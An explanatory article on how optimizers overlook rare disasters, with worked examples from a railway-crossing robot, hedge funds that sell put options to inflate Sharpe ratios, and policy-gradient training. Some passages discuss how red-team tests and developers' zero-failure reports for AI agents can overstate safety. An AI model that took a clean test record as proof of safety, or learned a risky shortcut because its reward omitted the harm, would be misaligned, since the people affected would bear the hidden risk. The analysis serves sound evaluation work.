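# How optimizers overlook rare catastrophes: cases from finance, reinforcement learning, self-driving cars and AI agents

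## How a good average score can hide a rare disaster

An optimizer is any process that adjusts behaviour to raise a score. Examples include a training algorithm that tunes a neural network on the points it earns in a simulator, and an investment firm that keeps the managers with the best returns and dismisses the rest. The score is usually an average, and an average can look excellent even when the behaviour carries a small chance of an enormous loss. Investors use the term "tail risk" for the chance of losses far worse than the usual range of outcomes. The problem occurs in fund management, simulated robots, self-driving cars and, more recently, language models and the coding agents that companies build on them.

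Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called the agent, chooses its actions by a rule called a policy, which is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run from start to end. In a simulated navigation task described in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022), for example, a collision ends the run. Episodes earn different total rewards, and a policy's expected reward is the average of all the possible totals, weighted by probability. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards, which is a case of what decision theorists call maximising expected utility.

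*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that relying on average reward is still common practice, even though two policies with the same average can have very different chances of a rare outcome. The paper focuses on rare successes, such as an unusually fast program among a thousand attempts, but the same arithmetic applies to rare disasters.

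### A shortcut that almost always pays

Suppose a delivery robot can save time by cutting across a railway line instead of using the bridge. Each delivery is one episode. The shortcut adds 1 point to the score of every episode, but in 1 episode out of 100,000 a train hits the robot, which subtracts L points. The expected gain per episode is therefore 1 − L/100,000.

If L is 10,000, the expected gain from the shortcut is 1 − 0.1 = +0.9. An optimizer that maximises expected reward will settle on the shortcut even with perfect information about the trains. The calculation includes the full loss, but after it is multiplied by its probability, it is smaller than the value of the time saved.

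If L is 1,000,000, the expected gain is 1 − 10 = −9, and the same optimizer with the same perfect information would keep the robot on the bridge. But optimizers seldom have the true probabilities and work instead from a sample of episodes. If each episode has probability p of a collision, the probability that n independent episodes all pass without one is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Here p is 1 in 100,000, so the probability of no collisions in 20,000 episodes is about e^(−0.2), or 82%. In that case, every episode in the record is at +1, and the shortcut appears to add points without any risk.

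The other 18 teams also get the wrong answer. Most of them see exactly one collision, which lowers their average to 1 − 1,000,000/20,000 = −49. No sample of this size can produce an average near −9. The estimates are correct only when averaged across all the teams, where many +1s, a few −49s and an occasional −99 combine to give −9. That doesn't help a team that runs the test once.

Training can miss rare disasters for the same reason. Common policy-gradient methods run a batch of episodes, then shift the policy towards the actions that earned more reward in that batch. If none of those episodes includes a collision, the update doesn't account for the risk of one, and it makes the shortcut more likely.

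In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) explain why test averages are less reliable when failures are rare and severe. The standard guarantee for a sample average (Hoeffding's inequality) requires a number of episodes that grows with the square of the range of possible losses. This number is manageable for scores between 0 and 1. But if a car crash outweighs 100 million good miles, they calculate, the same guarantee requires 10^16 times as many trips as it would if a crash counted no more than an ordinary driving mishap. That figure is a worst case over all distributions. A direct calculation for the railway shortcut gives a smaller but still large number. The standard deviation per episode is about 3,160 points, so the standard error of the average falls to 1 point only after some 10 million episodes.

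### Four explanations, four remedies

A developer who finds the robot wrecked on the line can't tell from the wreck alone which of four explanations is right. The loss may have been counted but outweighed by gains elsewhere, it may have been too rare to appear in the sample, it may have been absent from the test conditions, or it may have been left out of the reward.

| Explanation | On the railway | What more of the same episodes would show | Remedy |
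|---|---|---|---|
| Counted and accepted | L = 10,000, and the optimizer knows p | An average that settles at +0.9 | Change the price or the objective, or decide that the risk is worth it |
| Too rare for the sample | L = 1,000,000 and 20,000 episodes | An average that settles at −9 | More episodes, or more of the dangerous ones |
| Absent from the test conditions | No trains run on the test track | An average that stays at +1 | Test where trains run |
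| Left out of the reward | The score counts only delivery time | An average that stays at +1 while robots pile up | Put the collision into the score |

More data solves the problem only when the sample was too small to represent the rare loss. As episodes accumulate, the sample average approaches the expected value of the developer's chosen score under the test conditions, but that value can itself leave out the disaster. If the test track has no trains, the probability of a collision with one is zero, so the probability of seeing no such collision in n episodes is (1 − 0)^n, which equals 1 for every n. If the score counts only delivery time, the logs may contain thousands of collisions that don't affect the average. And if the optimizer has already counted the loss and accepted it, there is no error for more data to correct.

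When an optimizer takes a risk that its average already accounts for, and the developer objects, the usual proposal is to replace the average with a risk measure. *R2L* (2025) describes several such measures as alternatives to expected return, which ignores how much outcomes vary. One of them maximises the average over only the worst share of outcomes. This average is called expected shortfall in finance and CVaR in machine-learning papers. In the railway example with L at 10,000, all the collisions fall into the worst 1% of episodes and make up a thousandth of it, so the average over that 1% is 1 − 10,000/1,000 = −9. An optimizer that maximises this number would stay on the bridge, whereas one that maximises the ordinary average would cross the line.

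However, the new objective does not help with a loss that is missing from the sample. In a sample of 20,000 episodes with no such loss, the worst 1% is 200 episodes, all scoring +1, so the expected shortfall looks as good as the mean. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, point out that estimates of extreme risk depend on only a few observations, and on even fewer further into the tail. They therefore fit a statistical model of extreme values to the bad outcomes in the sample, but a sample with no bad outcomes provides very little data for such a model.

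Testers can estimate the rate of a rare disaster with fewer trials by concentrating on the situations where it can happen. Suppose that a train is near the crossing in 1 delivery out of 1,000, and that all collisions happen then. Tests that use only those deliveries will produce a collision about once in 100 episodes, and dividing that rate by 1,000 gives the rate across all deliveries. Statisticians call this importance sampling. It works only if testers recognize that trains are a danger and can include them in the tests.

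Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly distinguishes sample size from test conditions. Kaur lists three requirements for inferring from a test how a system will behave in real use: a sample large enough to show the difference, test inputs that represent the inputs in use, and evidence that a system which passes has some general robustness rather than having learned to pass. A larger sample meets only the first requirement.

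In practice, these explanations overlap. Three of them apply to a robot that makes 20,000 deliveries on a closed line with a score that counts only minutes, and a developer who fixes one will see no improvement until the others are fixed too. The logs are the best place to start. If they show collisions and the score fell each time, other gains outweighed the penalty. If the score did not fall, the reward left collisions out. If the logs show no collisions, the developer needs to check whether the test could have produced one.

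### What a clean record proves: the rule of three

Testers often have nothing to report except that nothing went wrong. Zero failures in n trials suggests a failure rate of zero, but the record fits a range of positive rates too. A more useful figure is the rate at which a clean record would start to be surprising. If surprising means a probability of 5%, the rate p solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

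p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, n trials would pass without a failure less than one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, presented the rule to fellow surgeons in the early years of keyhole surgery, when some were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. They credit the formula to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30.

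For the railway robot, 20,000 clean episodes put the collision rate below 15 in 100,000. The true rate is 1 in 100,000. With L at 1,000,000, the record is compatible with any expected gain from +1 down to −149 per episode, so it doesn't show whether the shortcut is a good idea. A shortcut that gains g and risks L has a positive expected gain only if p is below g/L. By the same rule, showing this takes about 3L/g clean episodes, or three million in this case. A worse disaster requires a longer test, which is why required test miles become such an obstacle for self-driving cars.

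The rule requires fairly few tests when failures are common. Kaur applies the same arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a language model into harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without giving one and being wrongly certified. A public benchmark of 520 prompts is easily large enough for this test. A clean result is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a train hits the robot once in 100,000 deliveries and that trains never hit it. After 20,000 deliveries without a collision, they should still give the first possibility a 45% probability.

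*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds like 3/n can backfire when used in later decisions. In the railway example with L at 10,000, suppose the developer cautiously treats the bound of 15 collisions in 100,000 as the actual rate. The expected gain is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the developer rejects a shortcut whose true expected gain is +0.9. The decision should also account for the lower collision rates that are consistent with the record.

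The derivation of the rule of three multiplies 1 − p by itself n times, which assumes that the trials are independent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a shared cause breaks this assumption. An AI agent attempts a dangerous two-step task, and all its attempts succeed if a hidden condition is present and fail otherwise. The condition is present in a fraction r of campaigns, so each step on its own succeeds with probability r. If the steps were independent, the agent would complete both with probability r², but the real probability is r. With r at 1%, that is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000. Similarly, suppose that collisions on the railway come from a signal fault that occurs on one day in 100,000 and wrecks every robot that crosses that day. Then 20,000 deliveries on a single day amount to one trial, which is too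 few for the rule of three to give a useful bound.

The number of independent trials, n, is hard to find in published test results. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results that AI developers have reported. An OpenAI figure came from repeated runs of one task. An Anthropic figure counted tasks, each with up to 30 attempts, and tests of Google's Gemini allowed between 5 and 30 attempts depending on difficulty. These counts can't be put directly into a formula that assumes independent trials. A "0%" with no denominator is worse, since it may be a small number rounded down.

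The other assumption is that the trials take place under the same conditions as real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the transport assumption and say that the audit does not test it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) extends its method to tests with a different mix of tasks from real use, but the developer has to know how the two mixes differ, so the extension doesn't help with a condition nobody thought of.

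The rule of three assumes that the number of trials, n, was chosen in advance. A developer who restarts the count after every failure, without repairing anything, will eventually get a failure-free run of any length. Li and colleagues address this problem by instead bounding the probability that the next session produces a new kind of failure. Their bound stays valid however often the developer checks it before deciding to stop.

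### When a small chance of disaster is worth taking

Accepting some risk of disaster can still be rational. Every car journey carries some chance of killing somebody, and people still drive to the shops. A rule against any action that might cause a death would also stop ambulances from driving. Expected value is a coherent way to decide how much benefit justifies how much risk, provided that the calculation includes every loss and values it correctly.

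The case for the shortcut is stronger over many deliveries. Over a million deliveries with L at 10,000, the shortcut earns a million extra points and loses about ten robots, which subtracts 100,000. Even if twenty robots are lost, the operator finishes 800,000 points ahead of a competitor who used the bridge. The same reasoning gives Uesato and colleagues their threshold for the car. If one crash caused by the car outweighs 100 million faultless miles, the car should stay off the road if it crashes more often than once in 100 million miles. If it crashes less often than that, keeping it in the laboratory does more harm than good.

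The defence is weaker when a loss leaves the operator unable to continue. Suppose that each crossing increases the operator's whole fortune by 0.01%, and that a collision wipes the fortune out. The expected fortune grows by about 0.009% per episode, so an operator who maximises expected money will cross every time. After a million episodes, the expected fortune is about e^90 times the starting sum, but the chance that the operator has any money at all is e^(−10), or roughly 1 in 22,000. The average is enormous only because the fortune is so large in the rare histories without a collision. Economists usually respond by scoring what money is worth to its owner instead of the amount, which gives ruin a very low score. They keep expected utility as a principle, but accept that the raw average was the wrong score.

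Irreversible losses raise a related difficulty. After an ordinary collision, the developer can inspect the wreck, correct the estimates of p and L, and reroute the next robot. After an irreversible loss, the correction comes too late to use. Christiano (2016), in *Learning with Catastrophes*, reserves the word catastrophe for outcomes that developers would refuse to accept "even a single time", such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He judges a learning algorithm by two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs, so no amount of time saved can make up for hitting a pedestrian. The proposal assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, which a commenter on the post called a somewhat strong assumption. It looks too strong for anything that drives in traffic, where a car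 can do everything right and still kill someone. For such systems, someone still has to decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable, which brings back part of the trade-off that the two numbers were meant to avoid.

Expected value also goes wrong when the person who gains does not bear the loss. If the robot's operator gets the 1 point and the train's passengers bear the loss of 1,000,000, the operator's expected gain is +1, but the total for everyone is −9. (Managers of funds that sell options can be in much the same position with their clients' money.) Calculating more carefully will not help the operator account for the loss, because it is missing from the operator's reward. Even with L at 10,000, where the total is positive, the passengers get none of the 0.9 and were not asked whether they accept the risk. Ordinary driving is easier to defend partly because drivers bear much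 of the risk themselves, and because liability law and compulsory insurance make them pay for some of the harm they do to others.

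## Fund managers judged on steady returns

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, and many do not tell clients what they hold or how they trade, so clients have to judge managers by their record of gains and losses. A client who moves money to whoever has the steadiest record is optimizing on a small sample, much like the developer of the delivery robot. The difference is that fund managers know how clients compute the score and can choose trades to raise it.

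The most common score is the Sharpe ratio, which William Sharpe developed in 1966 to evaluate mutual fund managers:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) / standard deviation of returns.

The risk-free rate is what safe government debt pays. The standard deviation, which investors call volatility, measures how widely returns vary around their average. A fund that beats government debt by 6 percentage points a year with a volatility of 12 points has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. The S&P 500 index of large American companies had a ratio of 0.45 between 1926 and 2000, according to *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002). The paper also works out the highest ratio a manager with no skill can reach, and which trades produce it.

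### What the seller of a put option earns

A put option gives its buyer the right to sell an asset at a fixed price, the strike, up to a set date. Suppose a share index stands at 100 and the strike is 93. The option is "out of the money", meaning it pays nothing unless the index falls by more than 7%. If the seller collects a premium of 0.5 for each month of cover, in nearly every month they keep the premium and owe nothing. If the index drops to 70, the seller owes 23, which is 46 months of premiums.

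Andrew Lo of MIT showed in 2001 how good this can look by simulating a fund he named Capital Decimation Partners. The fund only sold put options, which required no forecasts. According to the blog Econbrowser, it would have turned $100 million in 1992 into $2.7 billion by 1999 without a losing year, while the same sum in the S&P 500 grew to $367 million.

### Why the ratio rewards a short right tail and a fat left one

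The Sharpe ratio penalises a return far above the average as much as one equally far below it. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary analyst who always knows which half of the firms in an industry will do better over the coming year, buys that half and bets against the other. On American data from 1981 to 1999, this strategy never has a losing year and earns about 64% a year in the typical industry. Yet its Sharpe ratio in utilities is only about 2.5, because some winning years were much bigger than others.

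A manager can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio, its average excess return divided by the standard deviation, by giving up the best returns. Suppose a fund's excess returns over four years are 5, 5, 5 and 45%. The average is 15%, the standard deviation is 17.3%, and the ratio is 0.87. If the 45% return is cut to 15%, the average halves to 7.5%, but the standard deviation falls to 4.3% and the ratio doubles to 1.73. The client is plainly worse off. Other investors will pay for the top returns, so the manager can sell them through a call option, which gives its buyer the gains above a set price. The fund then receives a guaranteed premium in place of a possible large gain.

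At the other end, the manager sells crash insurance. Suppose a crash has a 1% chance each month, and nervous investors pay 3 cents for each dollar of cover. The seller earns 2 cents on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 cents, so the monthly ratio is 0.2. Betting 10 cents on a coin toss has about the same standard deviation, but the insurance seller can lose 97 cents. Variance weights each squared deviation by its probability, so a 1% probability greatly shrinks the contribution of even a large loss.

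The general solution covers both tails. Scaling a bet up or down leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, so one can fix the average excess return at some level m and look for the zero-cost portfolio with the least variance. Let p be the true probability of an outcome and q the probability that option prices imply for it. Setting the derivative to zero for each outcome gives a return of

m + c(1 − q/p),

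where c is a positive constant. In a crash q is well above p, because people pay extra for money that arrives when they are poor, and the return is therefore very low. In a boom q/p shrinks towards zero, so the return can never exceed m + c. The right tail stops there. With the usual bell-curve assumptions about the index (strictly, about its logarithm), the left tail has no such limit.

Goetzmann and colleagues calculated how much selling options can raise a fund's Sharpe ratio, using an index that beats government debt by 10 percentage points a year with 15% volatility. The index alone has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.631. Selling 0.84 calls per share, with a strike close to the current price, raises the ratio to 0.731. A manager who sells calls and also sells 2.58 puts per share, with a strike 12% below the current price, reaches 0.743, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.748. If the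 index ends the year down 30%, each dollar this manager held in shares is worth 70 cents, but the fund loses 46 cents on the puts, leaving 24 cents. To a client who trusts the ratio, the increase from 0.631 to 0.748 looks like nearly 2 percentage points of extra return a year, though none of it comes from skill at picking investments.

For monthly returns, which many funds report, the same calculation shows the ratio rising only from 0.192 to 0.194, a gain hardly worth the effort for a manager. But these are true ratios, which include crashes at their actual frequency. The ratio a client computes from a few years of returns can be off by much more than this.

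### A fund that loses 70% in one month out of sixty

Suppose a fund gains 1% in most months but has a 1 in 60 chance each month of losing 70%. Its expected monthly return is

(59 × 1% − 1 × 70%)/60 = −0.18%.

With a risk-free rate of zero, the true Sharpe ratio is slightly negative. But the probability of 36 months without the loss is (59/60)^36, or about 55%. The record then shows a 43% gain over three years with no volatility. Because the Sharpe ratio divides by volatility, the client calculates an infinite ratio. *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data* (Rácz, 2019) describes the same result for a manager who sells one out-of-the-money option and keeps the rest of the money in risk-free assets.

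If a thousand managers run this fund, about 546 will have spotless records after three years and about 133 after ten. An investor who keeps only the managers with spotless records still has an expected return of −0.18% next month. The fund is worth holding only if the loss comes less than once in 71 months. By the rule of three, showing that takes about 213 months without a loss, or nearly 18 years. Goetzmann and colleagues note that for such strategies, even years of data may be a small sample.

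They also describe a similar case, that of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted in 1998 of the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry. The fund told the Art Institute of Chicago to expect returns of 1 to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, with losses only if the stocks behind its options fell by more than 30%. The museum lost nearly $43 million. Goetzmann and colleagues infer from a newspaper account that the fund had sold put options. The promised returns fit that inference well, but the newspaper account isn't enough to establish how much of the loss the options caused.

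### The manipulation-proof measure and the peso problem

The same four economists later looked for a score that a manager could not raise without real information. In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-Proof Performance Measures* (2007) they showed that one exists and that it resembles an average of a power utility function over the return history. Rácz gives the formula:

Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln[(1/T) Σ ((1 + r)/(1 + f))^(1 − ρ)].

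The sum runs over the T periods of the record. In each period, r is the fund's return and f is the risk-free rate, and Δt is the length of a period in years. The parameter ρ measures how much the investor dislikes risk, and Rácz uses values from 2 to 4. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, interprets Θ as a certainty equivalent, the steady excess return an investor would find as good as the fund's actual history. Morningstar, which rates funds for the public, uses a very similar measure with ρ set to 3.

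In the example, ρ is 3 and the risk-free rate is zero, so an ordinary month contributes 1.01^(−2), or 0.98, to the sum, and the month of the loss contributes 0.3^(−2), or 11.1. The average over 59 gains and one loss is 1.149. Its logarithm is 0.139, and multiplying that by −6 gives a Θ of −0.834, or −83.4% a year. This rate is continuously compounded, so it corresponds to losing 57% of one's money in a year. Without the loss, the average is 0.98 and Θ is +11.9%.

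| Risk aversion ρ | Sixty gains of 1% | Fifty-nine gains and one loss of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +11.9% | −34.5% |
| 3 | +11.9% | −83.4% |
| 4 | +11.9% | −180.9% |

The Sharpe ratio would also turn negative once the loss is in the record, so this example doesn't show what the new measure adds. Suppose instead that the fund gains 2.2% in each good month, while a second fund alternates between gains of 10.2% and losses of 8.2%. Both average about 1% a month with a volatility of 9.2%, so they have the same Sharpe ratio. With ρ at 3, Θ is −72% for the fund with the crash and −3% for the other.

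Milder tails make much less difference. For a fund with 6% monthly volatility and ρ at 3, Maillard finds that one unit of negative skewness, the standard measure of a longer left tail, raises the penalty for risk by only about 3%. The penalty grows substantially when either volatility or ρ is high.

The measure also prevents a form of manipulation that depends on timing. A manager who starts the year with a lucky gain can protect a high Sharpe ratio by moving everything into safe assets, while one who starts badly gets the best ratio by borrowing to make larger bets, and neither move serves the client. Θ adds up a separate term for each period, so past luck gives the manager no reason to change strategy.

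The table also shows the measure's limit. Every entry in the column without the loss is the same, because an investor's dislike of losses has no effect on a record that contains none. Economists call this the peso problem, after the Mexican peso, whose price in forward markets reflected the risk of a devaluation for years before it came. Goetzmann and colleagues suspected in 2002 that the problem might be everywhere in an industry that rewards high Sharpe ratios. The 2007 measure is manipulation-proof in the sense that managers without information can't raise their expected score. But a client usually meets only one manager, and more than half of the thousand in the example have a Θ of +11.9% after three years, although the average over all of them is far below zero.

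A fund's record can still look suspicious before anything goes wrong. Rácz describes the "doubt ratio", a screen that Brown and colleagues built from the same measure in 2010. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus one, and it estimates how risk-averse a manager would have to be to choose such steady returns. Brown and colleagues found ratios significantly above 150 at 34 of 1,710 hedge funds, and other statistical tests for manipulated returns flagged about 80% of those 34. A perfectly steady 1% a month gives an infinite ratio, but a fund that earns the same 1% with 2% volatility scores about 51, so a little ordinary market noise can keep the screen from detecting the puts.

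### Why pay schemes struggle to screen out imitators

If clients can't tell skill from hidden risk in a manager's record, they can't rely on a pay contract to screen out unskilled managers either. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that any pay scheme meant to reward superior performance can attract managers with no superior information, and that these managers can capture a sizable part of the fees. An earlier version, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), sets out the construction.

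Suppose a skilled manager beats government bonds by 10% every year, and an imitator with $100 million wants the same record. The imitator sells 110 million options, each of which pays $1 if the share index falls below some level, and picks the level so that each option costs 1/11 of a dollar. The sale brings in $10 million, so the fund now holds $110 million, which is what it would owe if the options paid out. If they expire worthless, the fund is 10% ahead, and the imitator can hold bonds for the rest of the year. If they pay out, the fund loses everything. The chance of that is at most 1 in 11, because shares return more than bonds on average, which makes the true chance of a fall lower than the option's price implies.

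The imitator has at least a 1/1.1^10, or 38.6%, chance of surviving ten years. Hedge funds typically charge "two and twenty", meaning 2% of assets each year plus 20% of gains above a benchmark. Foster and Young calculate that, if bonds pay 5%, the skilled manager earns over $80 million in ten years and the imitator can expect more than $40 million, even though the imitator's strategy adds nothing on average.

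They then test the usual reforms. A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, makes no difference to a fund that rises every year until it collapses. Holding the bonus back for ten years costs the imitator something, but the fake gains compound in the meantime. The fund has a 38.6% chance of surviving to pay a bonus of $43.3 million, so the bonus has an expected value of about $17 million, on top of the annual 2% fee. (The working paper gives $43.3 million as the expected value, apparently without multiplying by the chance of survival.) Making managers invest their own money in the fund doesn't help either, because fairly priced options leave the expected value of that stake unchanged. The manager may also be able to cancel the exposure with private trades. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* likewise finds trading restrictions essential, since managers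 could otherwise undo the incentives in their fees.

Penalties also fail to separate skilled managers from imitators, because any penalty large enough to keep out the imitators keeps out the skilled managers as well. Suppose the manager must deposit $1 and forfeits it if the fund collapses. An imitator with a 38.6% chance of collecting the fee and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit breaks even at a fee of 0.614/0.386, or $1.59. A skilled manager could instead invest the dollar privately at the same 10% advantage and gain an extra $1.59 over the ten years, so the skilled manager won't accept a fee below $1.59 either.

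The argument assumes that imitators care only about their expected earnings, but a 61% chance of public ruin must deter some who worry about their reputations. Foster and Young reply that a cautious imitator can spread the risk by opening several funds under separate names. They also note that an honest manager who believes in a strategy that amounts to selling crash insurance will produce the same record and do the same damage.

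A score can be manipulation-proof even though no contract is, because a score can penalize a collapse more heavily than a contract can. When the imitator's fund collapses to nothing, that single year sends Θ to minus infinity if ρ is above 1. Under any contract, the manager loses at most the deposit.

### Earning a premium or gaming the measure

Selling crash insurance is also an honest business. Shareholders want protection, and nobody would provide it at a price that only covered the expected claims. On this view, Capital Decimation Partners is no more a trick than a company that insures houses against earthquakes. A large loss doesn't prove deception, either. *Option Strategies* quotes the hedge fund manager Victor Niederhoffer, who wrote to his investors after heavy losses: "We took risks. We were successful for a long time."

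The same paper cites evidence that the premium has been large. Coval and Shumway found that selling a put and a call together on the S&P 500, with strikes close to the current index, returned 3.15% a week. Volatility was high, at 19% a week, but the annual Sharpe ratio was still 1.19, more than double the stock market's.

Investors can't tell from a clean record whether a fund earns such a premium. In the earlier example, they paid 3 cents to insure a dollar against a crash with a 1% chance. If they had paid 1 cent, the seller would have earned nothing on average. At either price, the seller has about a 70% chance of going three years without a claim and so showing a steady profit. Whether it earns a premium depends on the price of the insurance relative to the claims it eventually has to pay.

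In *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011) examine when the apparent gains from selling options on a share index are statistically significant. An option's price implies a forecast of how much the market will move, called implied volatility. If that forecast is right on average, selling options can still appear to beat the index, but the evidence is weak. The chance that the measured advantage is negative is close to one half, and establishing the advantage with monthly data takes thousands of observations. When implied volatility is higher than the volatility that follows, the seller's gain can be large and statistically significant. They offer this gap in volatility as the explanation for the good results investors have had from holding the S&P 500 and selling calls on it.

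The evidence favours a real premium, at least for options on the main American index. Its size is harder to estimate, because the peso problem affects the whole market's record as well as a single fund's. The studies that measure the premium cover a limited period. A crash worse than any in that period would lower the estimate, and nobody can determine its probability from the data.

Even if selling puts earns a real premium, that doesn't justify a fee for skill, because anyone can sell puts by a fixed rule. A client should compare the manager's returns with what the rule would have earned over the same months. Goetzmann and colleagues propose a similar comparison, between managers with high Sharpe ratios and the best strategy for inflating the ratio.

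Which of the four explanations fits a collapsed fund depends on whose decision we examine. Clients who knew about the puts, and invested only what they could afford to lose, had considered the possible loss and accepted it. For clients who saw only three years of steady returns, the loss was too rare to appear in that sample. The manager may have understood the risk, but most of the loss fell on other people's money and so was not part of the manager's reward.

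Someone has to look at a fund's positions to tell these cases apart. Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers must show clients more of their strategies and risks, because a track record alone cannot distinguish them from unskilled ones. But partial disclosure may not be enough. American hedge funds have filed risk reports with regulators since the financial crisis, and *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016) examined how much a fund's true risk can vary while its report stays the same. The range was especially wide for funds that held options and did not report value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a fund should rarely exceed.

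## Reinforcement learners that seldom meet the disaster in training

A reinforcement learner learns only from the episodes it runs, so one that takes the railway shortcut may have no data about trains. By contrast, the imitator who sells options to copy a skilled manager's returns knows that a crash can ruin the fund. The learner's episodes also depend on its policy, so as it learns to avoid a disaster, the disaster disappears from its training data, and later updates can undo what it learned.

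### One policy-gradient update

After each batch of episodes, a policy-gradient program works out, for every episode, how to change the network's weights so that the actions in it become more likely. It multiplies that change by the episode's total reward, averages over the batch, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction. The quantity it averages is

R × Σ ∇ log π(a|s),

where R is the episode's reward, π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, show that this estimate equals the true gradient of expected reward on average, even in traffic, where the next situation depends on more than the present one.

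Suppose the railway robot has L = 1,000,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision on each crossing. The shortcut earns 1 point and the bridge earns 0. A single adjustable number z sets the probability of taking the shortcut, q = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and q is now 0.9. The formula gives R × (1 − q) for each crossing and zero for each trip over the bridge.

A batch of 1,000 episodes contains about 900 crossings, so it has no collision with probability (1 − 1/100,000)^900, or 99.1%. The gradient for such a batch is 900 × 0.1/1,000 = +0.09, which makes the shortcut more likely. A batch with one collision gives 0.09 − 1,000,000 × 0.1/1,000, or about −99.9. The average over both kinds of batch is

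0.991 × 0.09 − 0.009 × 99.9 = −0.81.

The average update, −0.81, correctly pushes the policy towards the bridge, but no single update is close to that value. About 99 updates in 100 push it towards the shortcut, and the other one pushes it away a thousand times harder. A developer who stops after 50 updates has a more than 60% chance of getting a policy that never encountered a train in training.

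Raising the penalty for a collision doesn't solve the problem of rare accidents. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors consider a car learning to overtake, with rewards between −1 and 1 for ordinary episodes and −r for an accident of probability p. Accidents lower the expected reward by only pr. If r is far below 1/p, the car may learn a policy that causes some accidents but completes more overtakes. To reduce the accident probability to one in a billion, r must be far more than a billion. But the variance of the reward grows roughly as pr², and it takes an average of 1/p episodes to produce a single accident. Even with a penalty large enough to change the optimal policy, accidents are therefore too rare for the training sample to capture. Subtracting a baseline from the reward, the usual way to reduce noise, helps little because the baseline becomes just as hard to estimate.

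They respond by leaving safety to a planner that involves no learning. A network first chooses what they call desires, such as a target speed, a lane position and which cars to give way to. The planner then finds a path that fits those desires and obeys fixed rules, such as staying on the road and keeping clear of other cars. They tried this on a stretch of road where traffic merges from both sides, and they call the trial a demonstration because it used proprietary software. The rules use the predicted paths of other cars, so a bad prediction could still lead to a crash.

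*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) shows that if the reward is zero except in an event of probability ε, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one episode is at most √ε. For the collision penalty alone, this bound is about 0.003. Averaging over n episodes multiplies the ratio by √n, so the signal matches the noise only after about 100,000 episodes, or 100 of the robot's updates.

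Rare rewards can also be hard to learn from. In *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events*, Ecoffet and André (2021) studied an agent that must find a partner to cooperate with when most candidates aren't interested. Policy-gradient methods struggled to find the best policy, while an evolution strategy, which searches over policies directly, was unaffected by the rarity. But no method that compares policies by their scores can learn about a disaster that is missing from every training episode, because the disaster never affects those scores.

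### How clipping and normalisation shrink the loss

In the toy example, if each step is a tenth of the gradient, a single collision is enough to lower q from 90% to 0.04%. But in a real network the same weights also control steering and speed, and a step a thousand times larger than usual could ruin the whole policy. Developers therefore limit the size of rewards or updates, which also limits how much the network can learn from a disaster.

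Reward clipping limits every reward to a fixed range. DeepMind's early Atari-playing programs, for example, counted every gain as +1 and every loss as −1. On the railway, a collision would then subtract 1 point instead of a million. The expected gain from the shortcut would be +0.99998, so more training would only reinforce crossing the line.

Gradient clipping leaves the rewards unchanged but shortens any update that exceeds a set length. With a limit of 1, the gradient from the collision shrinks from −99.9 to −1. The clipped update cancels about 11 ordinary updates of +0.09, but there are about 110 ordinary updates for every one with a collision. The average update now makes the shortcut more likely, and over training the robot comes to take it about 99% of the time.

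Another kind of clipping limits how far the policy can profitably move in one update. *ReMaRL* (2026) sets out the usual formula, in which r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability and A is a score for how good the action turned out to be:

min{rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A}.

If A is negative and r has fallen below 1 − ε, this expression no longer changes with r. If ε is 0.2, a common setting, and the shortcut starts with a probability of 90%, a collision stops pushing that probability down in that update once it falls below 72%, however large L is.

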